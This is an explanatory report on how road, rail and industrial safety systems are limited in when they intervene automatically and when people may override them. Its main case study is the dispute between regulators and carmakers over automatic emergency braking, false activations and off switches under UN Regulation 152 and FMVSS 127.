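# Limits on automatic intervention and human override in road, rail and industrial safety systems

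## Why safety systems are not allowed to intervene whenever they can

Cars, trains, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and factory machines have safety systems that act to prevent harm without waiting for a person. Such an action is called an automatic intervention. For example, a car brakes when its sensors detect an obstacle and the driver has not reacted. Train protection brakes a train that passes a stop signal or approaches one too fast. In a chemical plant, a valve shuts when the pressure rises above a set value.

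Engineers could make most of these systems intervene more often, but intervening carries its own risks. A car that brakes hard on a highway may avoid one collision and cause another behind it. Safety rules and design practice therefore limit these systems by requiring designers to weigh the harm of intervening against the harm of not intervening, let a person override the system, and specify the state it enters when something breaks.

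### Two errors and a threshold

A safety system can miss a hazard, or it can act when there is none, which is called a false activation. Because sensor readings are never certain, a system designed to act on weaker evidence misses fewer hazards but has more false activations.

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, work out where to set the trigger for a collision alarm, and their reasoning carries over to any intervention. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available at that moment, that the hazard is real. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a needless intervention. Assume for now that the intervention always works, so that acting on a real hazard costs nothing. Holding back then costs pM on average, because harm follows only if the hazard is real. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

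pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed hazard does 100 units of harm and a needless intervention does 1. The threshold for intervening is then a probability of 1/101, just under 1 percent, so the system should brake even when the hazard is very probably not real. If a needless intervention does 10 units of harm instead, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9 percent. With the same obstacle and sensor, a 5 percent probability of danger therefore justifies braking in the first case but not in the second.

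Interventions sometimes fail, which raises the threshold. If braking prevents the harm only half the time, M is halved in the formula and the threshold rises from 9 percent to roughly 17 percent. The probability p is also only an estimate. Motro and colleagues show that if the estimate is never off by more than e, the error adds at most e(F + M) to the expected loss. This limit grows with F and M, so inaccurate estimates matter most where the stakes are high. With a miss at 100 and a needless intervention at 10, being off by up to five percentage points can add up to 5.5 units of expected loss per decision.

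The hard part in practice is F, which depends heavily on what the system does. On the road, mistaken emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that manufacturers therefore tuned emergency braking for an extremely small rate of false activations and accepted more misses in exchange. The same paper proposes gentler braking that limits how abruptly the deceleration builds up. A false activation would then do less harm, so the designer could set a lower threshold.

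Railway engineers similarly propose stricter limits on false braking than on false horn alarms. For trains that detect obstacles automatically, the KOMPAS project suggested a limit of one false emergency braking per 10,000 hours, because a needless stop holds up other trains. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposes allowing one false alarm per 100 hours for the warning horn, a hundred times as many, because a needless horn mainly disturbs people who live near the track.

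*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated driving contest in which needless braking carried little penalty. In replays of logged runs, an early setting of the emergency brake triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing was wrong. The contest did not zero the score of a car hit from behind, which favored cautious braking. The developers acknowledge that causing rear-end collisions would be a severe hazard on a real road.

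Better sensing can reduce both missed and unnecessary interventions, up to a point. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a second safety channel for an automated research vehicle, with its own laser scanner and the ability to brake independently. On a tight turn, a monitored zone that is too narrow detects an obstacle too late for the car to stop, while one that is too wide flags curbs and parked cars as hazards. The system therefore fits the zone to the path the car's body will sweep. In simulated trials with an obstacle at the outer edge of the turn, this was the only one of three zone shapes that detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision. Before the system brakes for a predicted collision, the prediction must also persist over several consecutive scans. This keeps one noisy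 reading from stopping the car, but it delays braking in a real emergency.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares automatic braking with a warning when a driver has failed to brake behind a slowing car. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognizes both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. A warning works only if the driver also responds. With illustrative probabilities of 95, 99 and 70 percent for these three conditions, braking prevents about 94 percent of the accidents and a warning prevents about 66 percent. Both systems are equally likely to respond mistakenly to a safe situation, but mistaken braking is more serious than a false warning. One way to reduce these mistakes is to delay the decision and collect more evidence. This suits braking better than warning, because a late warning leaves the driver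 too little time to respond.

### Rare hazards and frequent alarms

Because serious hazards are rare, even a detector that makes few errors can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets one real hazard per million kilometers, and its detector never misses a hazard but raises one false alarm per 10,000 kilometers. Over a million kilometers, it would give 100 false alarms and one true one. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometers a year would get a false alarm about every eight months and a true one about every 67 years.

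When an event is rare enough, most alarms for it are false even if the detector is good. This is called the base-rate effect. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this point about collision warnings and adds that experience with other technologies suggests drivers dislike false warnings.

Even if the car in the example never misses a real danger, braking at every alarm can do more harm than good. If a miss counts as 100 units of harm and a needless braking as 1, the 100 false activations do exactly as much harm as the one prevented accident would have done. If a needless braking counts as 10, they do 1,000 units of harm to prevent 100, and the engineers would have to cut false alarms tenfold, to one per 100,000 kilometers, just to break even.

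### Proportionality, before and after installation

Proportionality is the rule that the risk a safety measure removes must justify its cost and any danger it creates. It applies first when a legislator, regulator or company decides whether a system must be installed, by weighing the price of equipment and upkeep against the accidents it would prevent over many years. British law frames this as what is "reasonably practicable". The rule applies again to each intervention once the system is in place, but the decision must then be made in seconds, on the evidence available at that moment.

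Whether a safety system is worth installing is a separate question from whether it should intervene in a given situation. Train protection might be too expensive for a quiet branch line even if every brake application it made there would be justified. A cheap sensor may be worth fitting to every car, but braking on its signal may still be wrong on an icy road with a truck close behind.

Cost does not always justify leaving out an automatic system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed failures that develop within a few seconds without warning, using a pressurized water reactor as an example. She argued that such failures require a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed", and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

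### Override, bypass and default states

An override is a person's action that cancels or replaces one automatic intervention while the system stays on. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes soft protection, which a driver can override, from hard protection, which a driver cannot. A steering wheel that stiffens against a dangerous lane change but yields to a stronger push is soft protection. The protection is hard if the car temporarily stops responding to the steering input. Japan's national program for safer vehicles adopted the guideline that a driver must be able to override an assistance system in action. This ability may be of little use during emergency braking because, as Inagaki points out, the driver would have to notice the braking, judge it to be wrong and intervene within a few seconds.

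A bypass temporarily switches off a safety function. This is called isolation on railways and usually deactivation in cars. People override a function in response to something that is happening, but they may bypass it hours before a hazard arises, without knowing it is coming and for an unrelated reason, such as a nuisance alarm or a production target. The function is then still off when the hazard arises. Operators can also bypass an interlock, which is a device or piece of logic that blocks an action until set conditions are met.

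Designers easily overlook people's motives for switching automation off. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators took over manual control at night unless a manager was there. That is a single anecdote, and it concerns ordinary process control rather than a safety function. Bainbridge linked it to the value people place on their own skill and to the boredom of a job with heavy responsibility and no chance to practice.

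Designers must also decide, separately from override and bypass, what should happen when the system itself breaks. A fail-safe default is the state they choose for the system to enter when a part, a signal or the power is lost. On a train with conventional air brakes, a loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes, so a burst hose stops the train. In a wrong-side failure, the system allows a dangerous condition instead of entering its safe state.

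Automatic shutdown depends on having a safe state to reach. Bainbridge recommended it where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air does not have this option, because someone or something must keep it stable and its critical systems must keep working after a fault. A driverless car can stop, but not safely everywhere. Its rules use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue its trip. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

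### Who should have the last word

The oldest view is that a human should always have final authority. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, argues that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. To command, the pilot must be involved and informed and must be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to behave predictably. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings making the argument about air traffic controllers, on the grounds that nobody can be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much automation is in use, as the engineer Amy Pritchett stressed in a talk covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard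 Global Airspace*.

Billings wanted a person in charge because aircraft, weather and computers all go wrong in ways that no designer foresaw, and people can reason under uncertainty and handle new situations. He also wanted automation to monitor the pilot, because people make mistakes too. The record of ground-proximity warnings supports this division of labor. After US airliners began using them in 1975, crashes of controllable aircraft into terrain fell sharply, even though the device only warns the pilot, who still does the flying.

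A second school would let the machine overrule the operator to stay within fixed limits. On Airbus airliners, the flight computers will not carry out a command that would take the aircraft outside set bounds. The case for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once without judging how much the aircraft will bear. Boeing chose soft limits. Aviation Today (1999) describes how warnings sound and the controls grow heavier as the pilot nears a threshold, but the pilot can still pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity to clear a mountain. Ron Rogers, an Airbus pilot who worked on aircraft design for the pilots' union, granted that such a maneuver may damage the airframe but said that hitting terrain damages it more.

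For cars, Inagaki and Sheridan find that hard protection prevents the most accidents because drivers cannot override it. But it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer misreads the traffic. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. The simulated computer made no errors, so bad experience with false activations cannot explain their reluctance. People apparently accept help with something they failed to do more readily than being stopped from doing something they chose to do.

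Inagaki and the American engineer Thomas Sheridan reject the idea that authority must always rest with the same party. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reproduces Sheridan's scale of automation, which runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. From level 6 upward, the human no longer holds final authority in Billings's sense.

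Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during takeoff. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort, and from V1 onward the pilot should take off and come back to land. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyze it, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tire or a bird strike can feel much like a failed engine. Inagaki compared the expected loss of each choice and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, it depends on the situation. Some combat aircraft already divide authority by time in this way. The computer warns of an approaching collision with the ground and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

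The result holds within a probability model and does not cover how designers can make the handover clear to the people involved. Unclear handovers can be fatal, as in the crash of an Airbus at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had unintentionally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and then tried to land anyway, so the two worked against each other with growing force. A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, is evidence against leaving everything to the crew. The pilots responded at once to a ground-proximity warning and applied full thrust, but they forgot that the speed brakes were still out. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have saved the aircraft.

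### What automation leaves to people

All three positions rely somewhere on a person to act when the automatic system does not. Bainbridge's paper is the classic account of why that person may be unable to do so. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tend to be the hardest tasks, and they come up when something has already gone wrong.

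Manual skill fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring a screen may control the plant like a beginner, making it oscillate around the target value. Rarely used knowledge is also slow to recall. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called to an emergency has to act on very little information.

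Watching an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

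The paper proposes modest remedies, either some hands-on control in every shift or simulator training. Simulator training cannot cover a fault that nobody has imagined, so it has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill and attention and did not measure how often fallbacks fail, so evidence is needed to decide how much weight the argument deserves in a given system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond automation to training, procedures and design, which also tend to treat human variability as a fault to control, although few of them would work unless people kept adapting.

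### The ten cases

In each of the following cases, someone deliberately set a limit on a safety system or on the people around it, and an accident or a body of evidence later showed where that limit was wrong or too weak. Some of these systems held back when they should have acted, and others stopped where stopping was dangerous. Four cases come from roads: automatic emergency braking and the driver's power to switch it off, the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, the Cruise accident of 2023, and Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco. The three railway cases are the Ladbroke Grove collision of 1999, the steam train Tangmere, whose crew shut off its train protection in 2015, and the practice of stopping trains as the safe default, examined through tunnel fires and a failure on the Cambrian line in Wales. The industrial cases are the Bayer plant explosion of 2008, the reactor accidents at Three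 Mile Island and Fukushima, and the guards and emergency stops on ordinary machines.

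## Automatic emergency braking: may the driver switch it off?

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too lightly. Nearly all new cars in the United States already have some version of it. European and American regulators both want cars to have the system, but the United Nations rule that applies in Europe allows an off switch under strict conditions, while the American standard forbids one.

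Both rules leave room for the driver to override a single braking, so the disagreement is only about deactivation.

### The United Nations rule

The UN commission UNECE draws up separate regulations for passenger cars and light vans (*UN Regulation No. 152*, 2020) and for heavy vehicles (*Regulation No 131*, 2014). Under Regulation 152, the driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver may do this by any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator hard to the floor (kick-down) or operating the turn signal. Each manufacturer must give the approval laboratory a list of the actions its system accepts.

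The car has to infer whether the driver is aware of the situation from their use of a pedal or lever, and it can get this wrong. A driver who stamps on the accelerator in panic, meaning to brake, gives the same input as one who has seen that the road is clear. A driver startled by a needless stop may not think to override it by accelerating.

Manufacturers may also fit an off switch. If they do, turning the system off must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h. The system must come back on at the next ignition, and until then a warning must tell the driver that it is off. These conditions remove much of the danger of a bypass, because a driver annoyed by a false activation on the highway cannot turn the system off at that speed, and a driver who wants it off permanently has to repeat the procedure on every trip.

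The 2020 text also allows the car to switch the system off automatically in some situations, for example off-road, under tow or in a car wash.

The rule has changed since 2020, but it still requires two deliberate actions to switch off emergency braking. The second series of amendments is now in force, and its official Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes a third supplement that took effect in September 2023. A sixth supplement went forward for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), on a site that tracks vehicle rules, it rewrites a paragraph about drivers who lose emergency braking because they switch off electronic stability control, the system that keeps a car from skidding. Turning off the braking in this indirect way must also take two deliberate actions. The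 supplement also adds collisions with bicycles to the stated scope and special provisions for vehicles with an automated driving system.

### The American ban

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its automatic emergency braking standard in May 2024, after Congress ordered one in 2021. The standard, FMVSS 127, covers vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, bars manufacturers from providing a control that puts the system into a mode where it no longer meets the performance requirements. In its reply to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) described this as a ban on a control whose sole purpose is deactivation.

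As an exception, a manufacturer may fit a secure off control in a vehicle owned by a law enforcement agency. Emergency braking is also allowed to switch off as a side effect when the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another vehicle system that would interfere with it comes on. It must come back on the next time the vehicle is started, unless the driver left the vehicle in a low-range mode meant for slow off-road driving.

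The American standard has no clause on whether a driver may override automatic braking while it is happening. In its tests, either the accelerator is released within half a second of the warning, or cruise control is on and nobody is pressing the accelerator. A car that lets its driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator can therefore still pass.

The standard requires much more braking performance than the UN rule did in 2020. The car must avoid touching the target in every test run. With a stationary car ahead and nobody pressing the brake pedal, it must do so at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h. The top speed of 100 km/h cited in most accounts of the rule applies to tests in which a robot presses the pedal about one second after the warning. The robot brakes moderately hard, at 0.4 g, but not hard enough to avoid the target, so the system must supply the rest of the braking.

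| Test | UN Regulation 152 (2020 text) | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | No contact up to 40 km/h; from 60 km/h, may hit at up to 35 km/h | No contact up to 80 km/h unaided, or 100 km/h with some braking by the driver |
| Pedestrian crossing | No contact up to 30 km/h; from 60 km/h, may hit at up to 45 km/h | No contact up to 60 km/h |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | No separate speed table | No contact up to 50 km/h |
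| Darkness | Speed table applies in daylight | Pedestrian tests with low beams and with high beams |

*The UN figures are for passenger cars on a dry road.*

A car that slows from 60 to 35 km/h before impact still has about a third of its kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The car would meet the 2020 UN limit for a stationary car but fail the American test.

### Braking earlier, on weaker evidence

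The carmakers mainly objected that the no-contact requirement would cause more false activations. Part of the reason is how early a car must brake to avoid contact. A car traveling at speed v that decelerates steadily at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so braking for a stationary obstacle must begin at least that long before the car would otherwise hit it.

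At a deceleration of 0.9 g, close to the limit on a dry road, the system must start braking 0.63 seconds before the predicted impact at 40 km/h and 1.26 seconds before it at 80 km/h. The brakes also need a moment to reach full force. Doubling the speed means the system must act twice as early, which leaves twice as long for whatever is in the way to move. Toyota raised this problem in its petition, arguing that a system can learn to allow for curves and parked cars but cannot predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who may change course and avoid the collision themselves.

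The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, was concerned about drivers following a car that brakes automatically. It simulated the test in which a child steps out from between parked cars and found that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to detect the child and start braking. A driver following that car could not react that fast. At the extremes of the test's tolerances, the car would have only 0.15 seconds, which the Alliance said was too short for any system. NHTSA checked the calculation and agreed that the tolerances made the test harsher than intended. It kept the test but moved the parked cars a little farther out.

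Volkswagen and Toyota proposed a compromise that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h. This would help cars that barely fail a test, which matters to a manufacturer that has to pass every time. But braking could start almost no later, so the decision to brake would rest on little better evidence. At 0.9 g, a car loses its last 10 km/h over 0.44 meters, a distance that a car at 80 km/h covers in 0.02 seconds. The top test speed affects timing far more, but NHTSA refused to lower that as well.

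The agency estimated that its compromise, allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians, would result in 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the rule's benefits for pedestrians.

NHTSA had no comparable figure for false activations. It acknowledged that current systems do brake needlessly and that it lacked data on how often. It therefore assumed in its analysis that cars built to the new standard would do so at the same rate as today's cars. In terms of the threshold formula, the agency had estimated the harm from a miss but had not measured how many needless brakings the rule would add. It said the carmakers were speculating, which was fair, since they had provided no data on frequency either.

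As a fallback, NHTSA argued that the benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs, so some extra rear-end collisions would be unlikely to outweigh them. A Reuters story published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, gives the agency's estimates as $354 million a year in costs and a net benefit of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. False activations would have to do nearly $6 billion of additional harm to cancel out the net benefit. This wide margin makes the agency's decision defensible even without the missing number. It doesn't show whether a lower top speed would have made a better rule, because that depends on how false activations increase with test speed, which nobody had measured.

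### Two track tests for false activation

The standard directly limits false activations with two tests at 80 km/h. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over a trench, measuring 2.4 by 3.7 meters and 25 millimeters thick. The plate is harmless to drive over, but metal returns a strong radar echo. In the second, the car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 meters apart.

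Each test is run both with and without the driver braking. In the braking version, the driver releases the accelerator 2.1 seconds before reaching the plate or the cars and starts braking 1.1 seconds before. At 80 km/h, those points are about 47 and 24 meters away. This version is meant to reveal whether a system treats ordinary braking as confirmation of an emergency and brakes harder than the driver intended.

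A car fails the American test if the system adds 0.25 g or more of peak deceleration to the driver's own braking. That is about 2.5 meters per second squared, enough to slow the car by 9 km/h in one second. The UN rule requires an emergency braking demand of at least 5 meters per second squared, so a car can pass the American test while braking unnecessarily at up to roughly half that strength. The limit is meant to prevent the hard stops that get a car hit from behind, and it lets manufacturers use mild braking early, when the evidence of a coming collision is still weak.

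The UN rule instead requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking when the driver would not recognize an impending collision. They must demonstrate this for a list of scenarios when an assessor examines the safety of the electronics. This criterion covers more than two test-track scenarios, but unlike the American criterion, which is a number any laboratory can check, it depends on a judgment about what a driver would recognize, and a system can sometimes detect a danger before the driver can.

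NHTSA concedes that its two tests are far from comprehensive. It chose them because it believes they represent the most common situations and address known engineering problems. For everything else, it relies on defect investigations and recalls. The Alliance objected that this was neither sufficient nor fair, because the standard would push manufacturers toward more sensitive systems. It compared the situation to early airbags, which deployed with enough force to injure some of the people they were meant to protect. NHTSA addressed that problem by changing the standard.

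NHTSA rejected the comparison with early airbags, which had to inflate with enough force to cause injuries in order to meet the standard of the time. The braking standard does not require a car to brake when there is no hazard. The agency saw a closer parallel in airbag inflators that burst and threw out debris because manufacturers made engineering mistakes while trying to meet a demanding standard.

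The distinction holds if sensors can tell real hazards from false ones at the required speeds. If they cannot, the requirement itself will cause some false activations, and the Alliance has the better analogy. Recalls also come late, because someone has to experience the fault and report it, and the manufacturer then has to find a remedy. An off switch would protect the driver in the meantime.

### Racetracks, parades and kayaks

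The carmakers therefore asked for the switch. The Alliance and Volkswagen listed situations in which emergency braking is inappropriate or dangerous, such as driving on a racetrack or steering around obstacles off-road. Others occur on public roads. In a parade, at a car show or in the convoy behind a cycle race, cars move slowly and very close to people and to one another, which can register on a sensor as an imminent collision.

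Other cases involved the car itself. A kayak or ski rack that sticks out over the windshield may enter the camera's view without being detected as a malfunction, and the system might brake for it. Finally, the carmakers mentioned roads where fixed structures set off false activations. A driver who passes such a place on the way to work would know when to expect one.

NHTSA answered that a well-designed system will detect an overhanging load and switch itself off. On racing, it pointed out that the law covers vehicles made primarily for public roads. A manufacturer that sells a fast car for the road must meet the standard even if some buyers take the car to a track, but it may build track-only cars that do not. The agency also considered the existing exceptions broad enough for off-road electric cars without a low-range gearbox, because these cars can turn emergency braking off as a side effect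 of an off-road mode.

These replies vary in strength. The answer on racing cars is legally sound, although it doesn't help the owner of an ordinary sports car at a track day. The answer on kayaks assumes that the system works as it should, but the carmakers were worried about systems that don't. The agency answered the point about parades and cycle races only with its general view that unusual circumstances do not justify an off switch.

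Its underlying concern was that a control meant for rare occasions would also be available the rest of the time. In both British and American industry, people tend to use maintenance bypasses for other purposes. A company may also have its own reasons to turn off a manufacturer's system, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic braking system on its test cars. Volkswagen had some evidence on how much this matters for private drivers.

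### How often European drivers switch it off

Volkswagen submitted records from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, all built to UN Regulation 152, so their drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking. Over more than 12 million trips, drivers turned it off on fewer than 0.005 percent, and it was turned off more than ten times in only 0.2 percent of the cars. Volkswagen and the Alliance concluded that letting drivers switch the system off through a multi-step procedure would hardly reduce its benefit.

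This comes to fewer than about 600 trips and some 60 cars. With more than ten deactivations each, 60 cars would account for roughly 600 deactivations by themselves. Allowing for rounding, most of the deactivations seem to have come from a few dozen cars, while almost all other drivers never used the control or tried it once or twice. The figures don't show why those few dozen drivers switched the system off. They may have driven regularly on racetracks, or their cars may have kept braking for no reason.

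NHTSA did not dispute the European numbers, but it refused to apply them to the United States because roads, lane design and driving habits differ between the two, and within Europe too. It said the petitioners had not shown that European drivers represent American ones. It also said that matching the UN rule was not a good enough reason to allow the control, given the safety concerns that it and others had raised.

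Americans might indeed use the switch more often, particularly if their cars had to brake earlier to meet a tougher standard and annoyed them more. But they would have to use it far more often to cause many deaths. NHTSA expects its standard to save at least 362 lives a year. If drivers switched the system off on 0.005 percent of trips, and those trips were as dangerous as any other, about one more person would die every 55 years. At a hundred times that rate, there would be just under two more deaths a year.

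Trips with the system off may well be more dangerous than average, which would raise the figure. Still, the calculation suggests that the conditions attached to the switch matter more than whether there is one. Volkswagen's cars turned the system back on at every ignition. If the system stayed off instead, a driver who switched it off once in annoyance could lose the protection for years, and the European data could not be used to defend that design.

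The same numbers also weaken the carmakers' case, because only the few dozen drivers in 30,000 who used the switch would be worse off without it. The case for the switch therefore depends on whether those drivers had good reasons to turn the braking off.

### Crashes prevented and braking for nothing

The measured benefit of emergency braking is large. NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, cites two estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In 2020 the institute estimated that cars with the system had 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. In 2022 it estimated that cars whose system also detects pedestrians had 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes.

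Those estimates describe an earlier generation of cars. In 2016, twenty manufacturers promised to make low-speed emergency braking standard by 2022, but the promise did not cover speeds above 40 km/h, where the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur. Halving crashes therefore does not necessarily halve deaths. Pedestrians are a particular problem because 77 percent of those killed die in the dark, when cameras have the least light.

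NHTSA forecasts that better automatic emergency braking systems would save 362 more lives and prevent 24,321 more injuries a year than current systems do on average. For comparison, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States in 2019, and motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians.

However, some cars and trucks have braked for nothing, which drivers call phantom braking. In 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles over it, after 376 reports and four crashes. That is about one report for every 1,100 vehicles and one crash for every 105,000. Many drivers don't report false activations that do no harm, so the true number is surely higher.

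Trucks have had similar trouble. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that the truck maker Paccar has issued a recall over automatic emergency brakes. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. It had 18 complaints of trucks braking with no obstacle on the road, including some that came to a complete stop in their lane. Truckers who commented on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles described systems that reacted to overpass shadows or guardrails on curves.

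Eighteen complaints are few, but a loaded truck stopped in a travel lane seriously endangers everyone behind it. A truck's weight and braking also change with its load, and liquid moves around in a tanker. Lewie Pugh of the owner-operators' association OOIDA told Congress in 2024 that, for this reason, technology that works well on a car may not work on a truck.

An inquiry into Tesla that NHTSA closed in July 2026 does not belong in this record, because the agency said it did not concern emergency braking. The distinction matters when counting such cases because cars also brake by themselves under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and a driver who feels a sudden jolt may not know which system caused it.

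In September 2025, France told the UN working party on automated vehicles that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports about automatic emergency braking (GlobalAutoRegs, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025). The French delegate also drew lessons from a fatal crash in Paris. The delegate of the international carmakers' association OICA replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. He added that the car in the Paris crash had been traveling at 140 km/h in the city, and he doubted that the braking rules were the main cause.

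His first reply assumes that drivers know that pressing the accelerator overrides the braking and can do so in time. Inagaki's doubts about overriding emergency braking apply here. The override is practically useless during a false activation that lasts one second.

None of these counts gives a rate per kilometer, and a reliable one would be hard to produce. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, point out that validating a system requires accurately distinguishing false activations from true ones. This is difficult on the road because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had not braked. A pedestrian, for example, might have stopped at the curb. Whether a driver calls the braking needless or a rescue will also depend on whether they had already seen the danger.

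UN members set up an expert group on emergency braking in January 2026, after the French intervention. GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA* lists an investigation of false positives among the group's tasks. Germany and Japan chair the group, which plans to submit a formal draft in September 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' delegate cautioned when the group was founded that wider tests could lead to more false activations. The industry had made the same argument in Washington two years earlier.

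### The proposed delay

The Alliance sued in January 2025 to overturn the American standard. The following month, the government asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, this left carmakers with a 2029 deadline that had not been withdrawn but seemed uncertain.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay the deadline by two years. Large manufacturers would have until September 1, 2031, and small ones until September 1, 2032. The 2029 deadline remains law until the agency issues a final rule. The public has 60 days from publication to comment.

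These reasons mark a change from NHTSA's view in 2024, when it took rapid progress as proof that the industry could comply by 2029. One car priced below the market average had avoided contact in nearly all of the agency's tests and touched the target at about 5 km/h or less in the rest. The insurers' institute had found that the share of vehicles that stopped in time in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 percent to 56 percent in a single model year.

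Two years later the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. According to the notice, the agency feared that manufacturers could not certify some vehicles and would be barred from selling them.

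NHTSA is now also asking for data on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking. In 2024 it dismissed the carmakers' warnings because they came without such data. The agency is now treating the question as open, though its request does not show that the warnings were right. The changes it announced would adjust the speed tolerances in the tests and add a procedure for checking that the car detects its own malfunctions, but they would not alter the ban on an off switch.

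Carmakers welcomed the proposal but want further changes. John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group also complained that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

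The harm from waiting is easier to estimate than the benefit. NHTSA forecasts that the complete rule will save 362 lives a year, but only once cars that meet it have replaced older ones. A two-year delay would therefore lead to far fewer than 724 additional deaths at first, with the rest coming later. The benefit depends on how many false activations manufacturers can eliminate in that time, and the agency is asking for that number.

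### Intelligent speed assistance

European law is more lenient about intelligent speed assistance, which *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) provides for. When a car exceeds the speed limit, the system may sound a warning or push back against the driver's foot on the accelerator. The driver can overrule it by pressing harder, and can also switch it off.

The threshold formula explains much of the difference. Speeding makes a crash more likely and more severe, but it seldom leads to one within the next second or two, so the probability of harm at any given moment is far too small to justify an emergency stop. It can justify a nudge, because a mistaken one, for example after the camera misreads a sign, barely inconveniences the driver and does not endanger the car behind.

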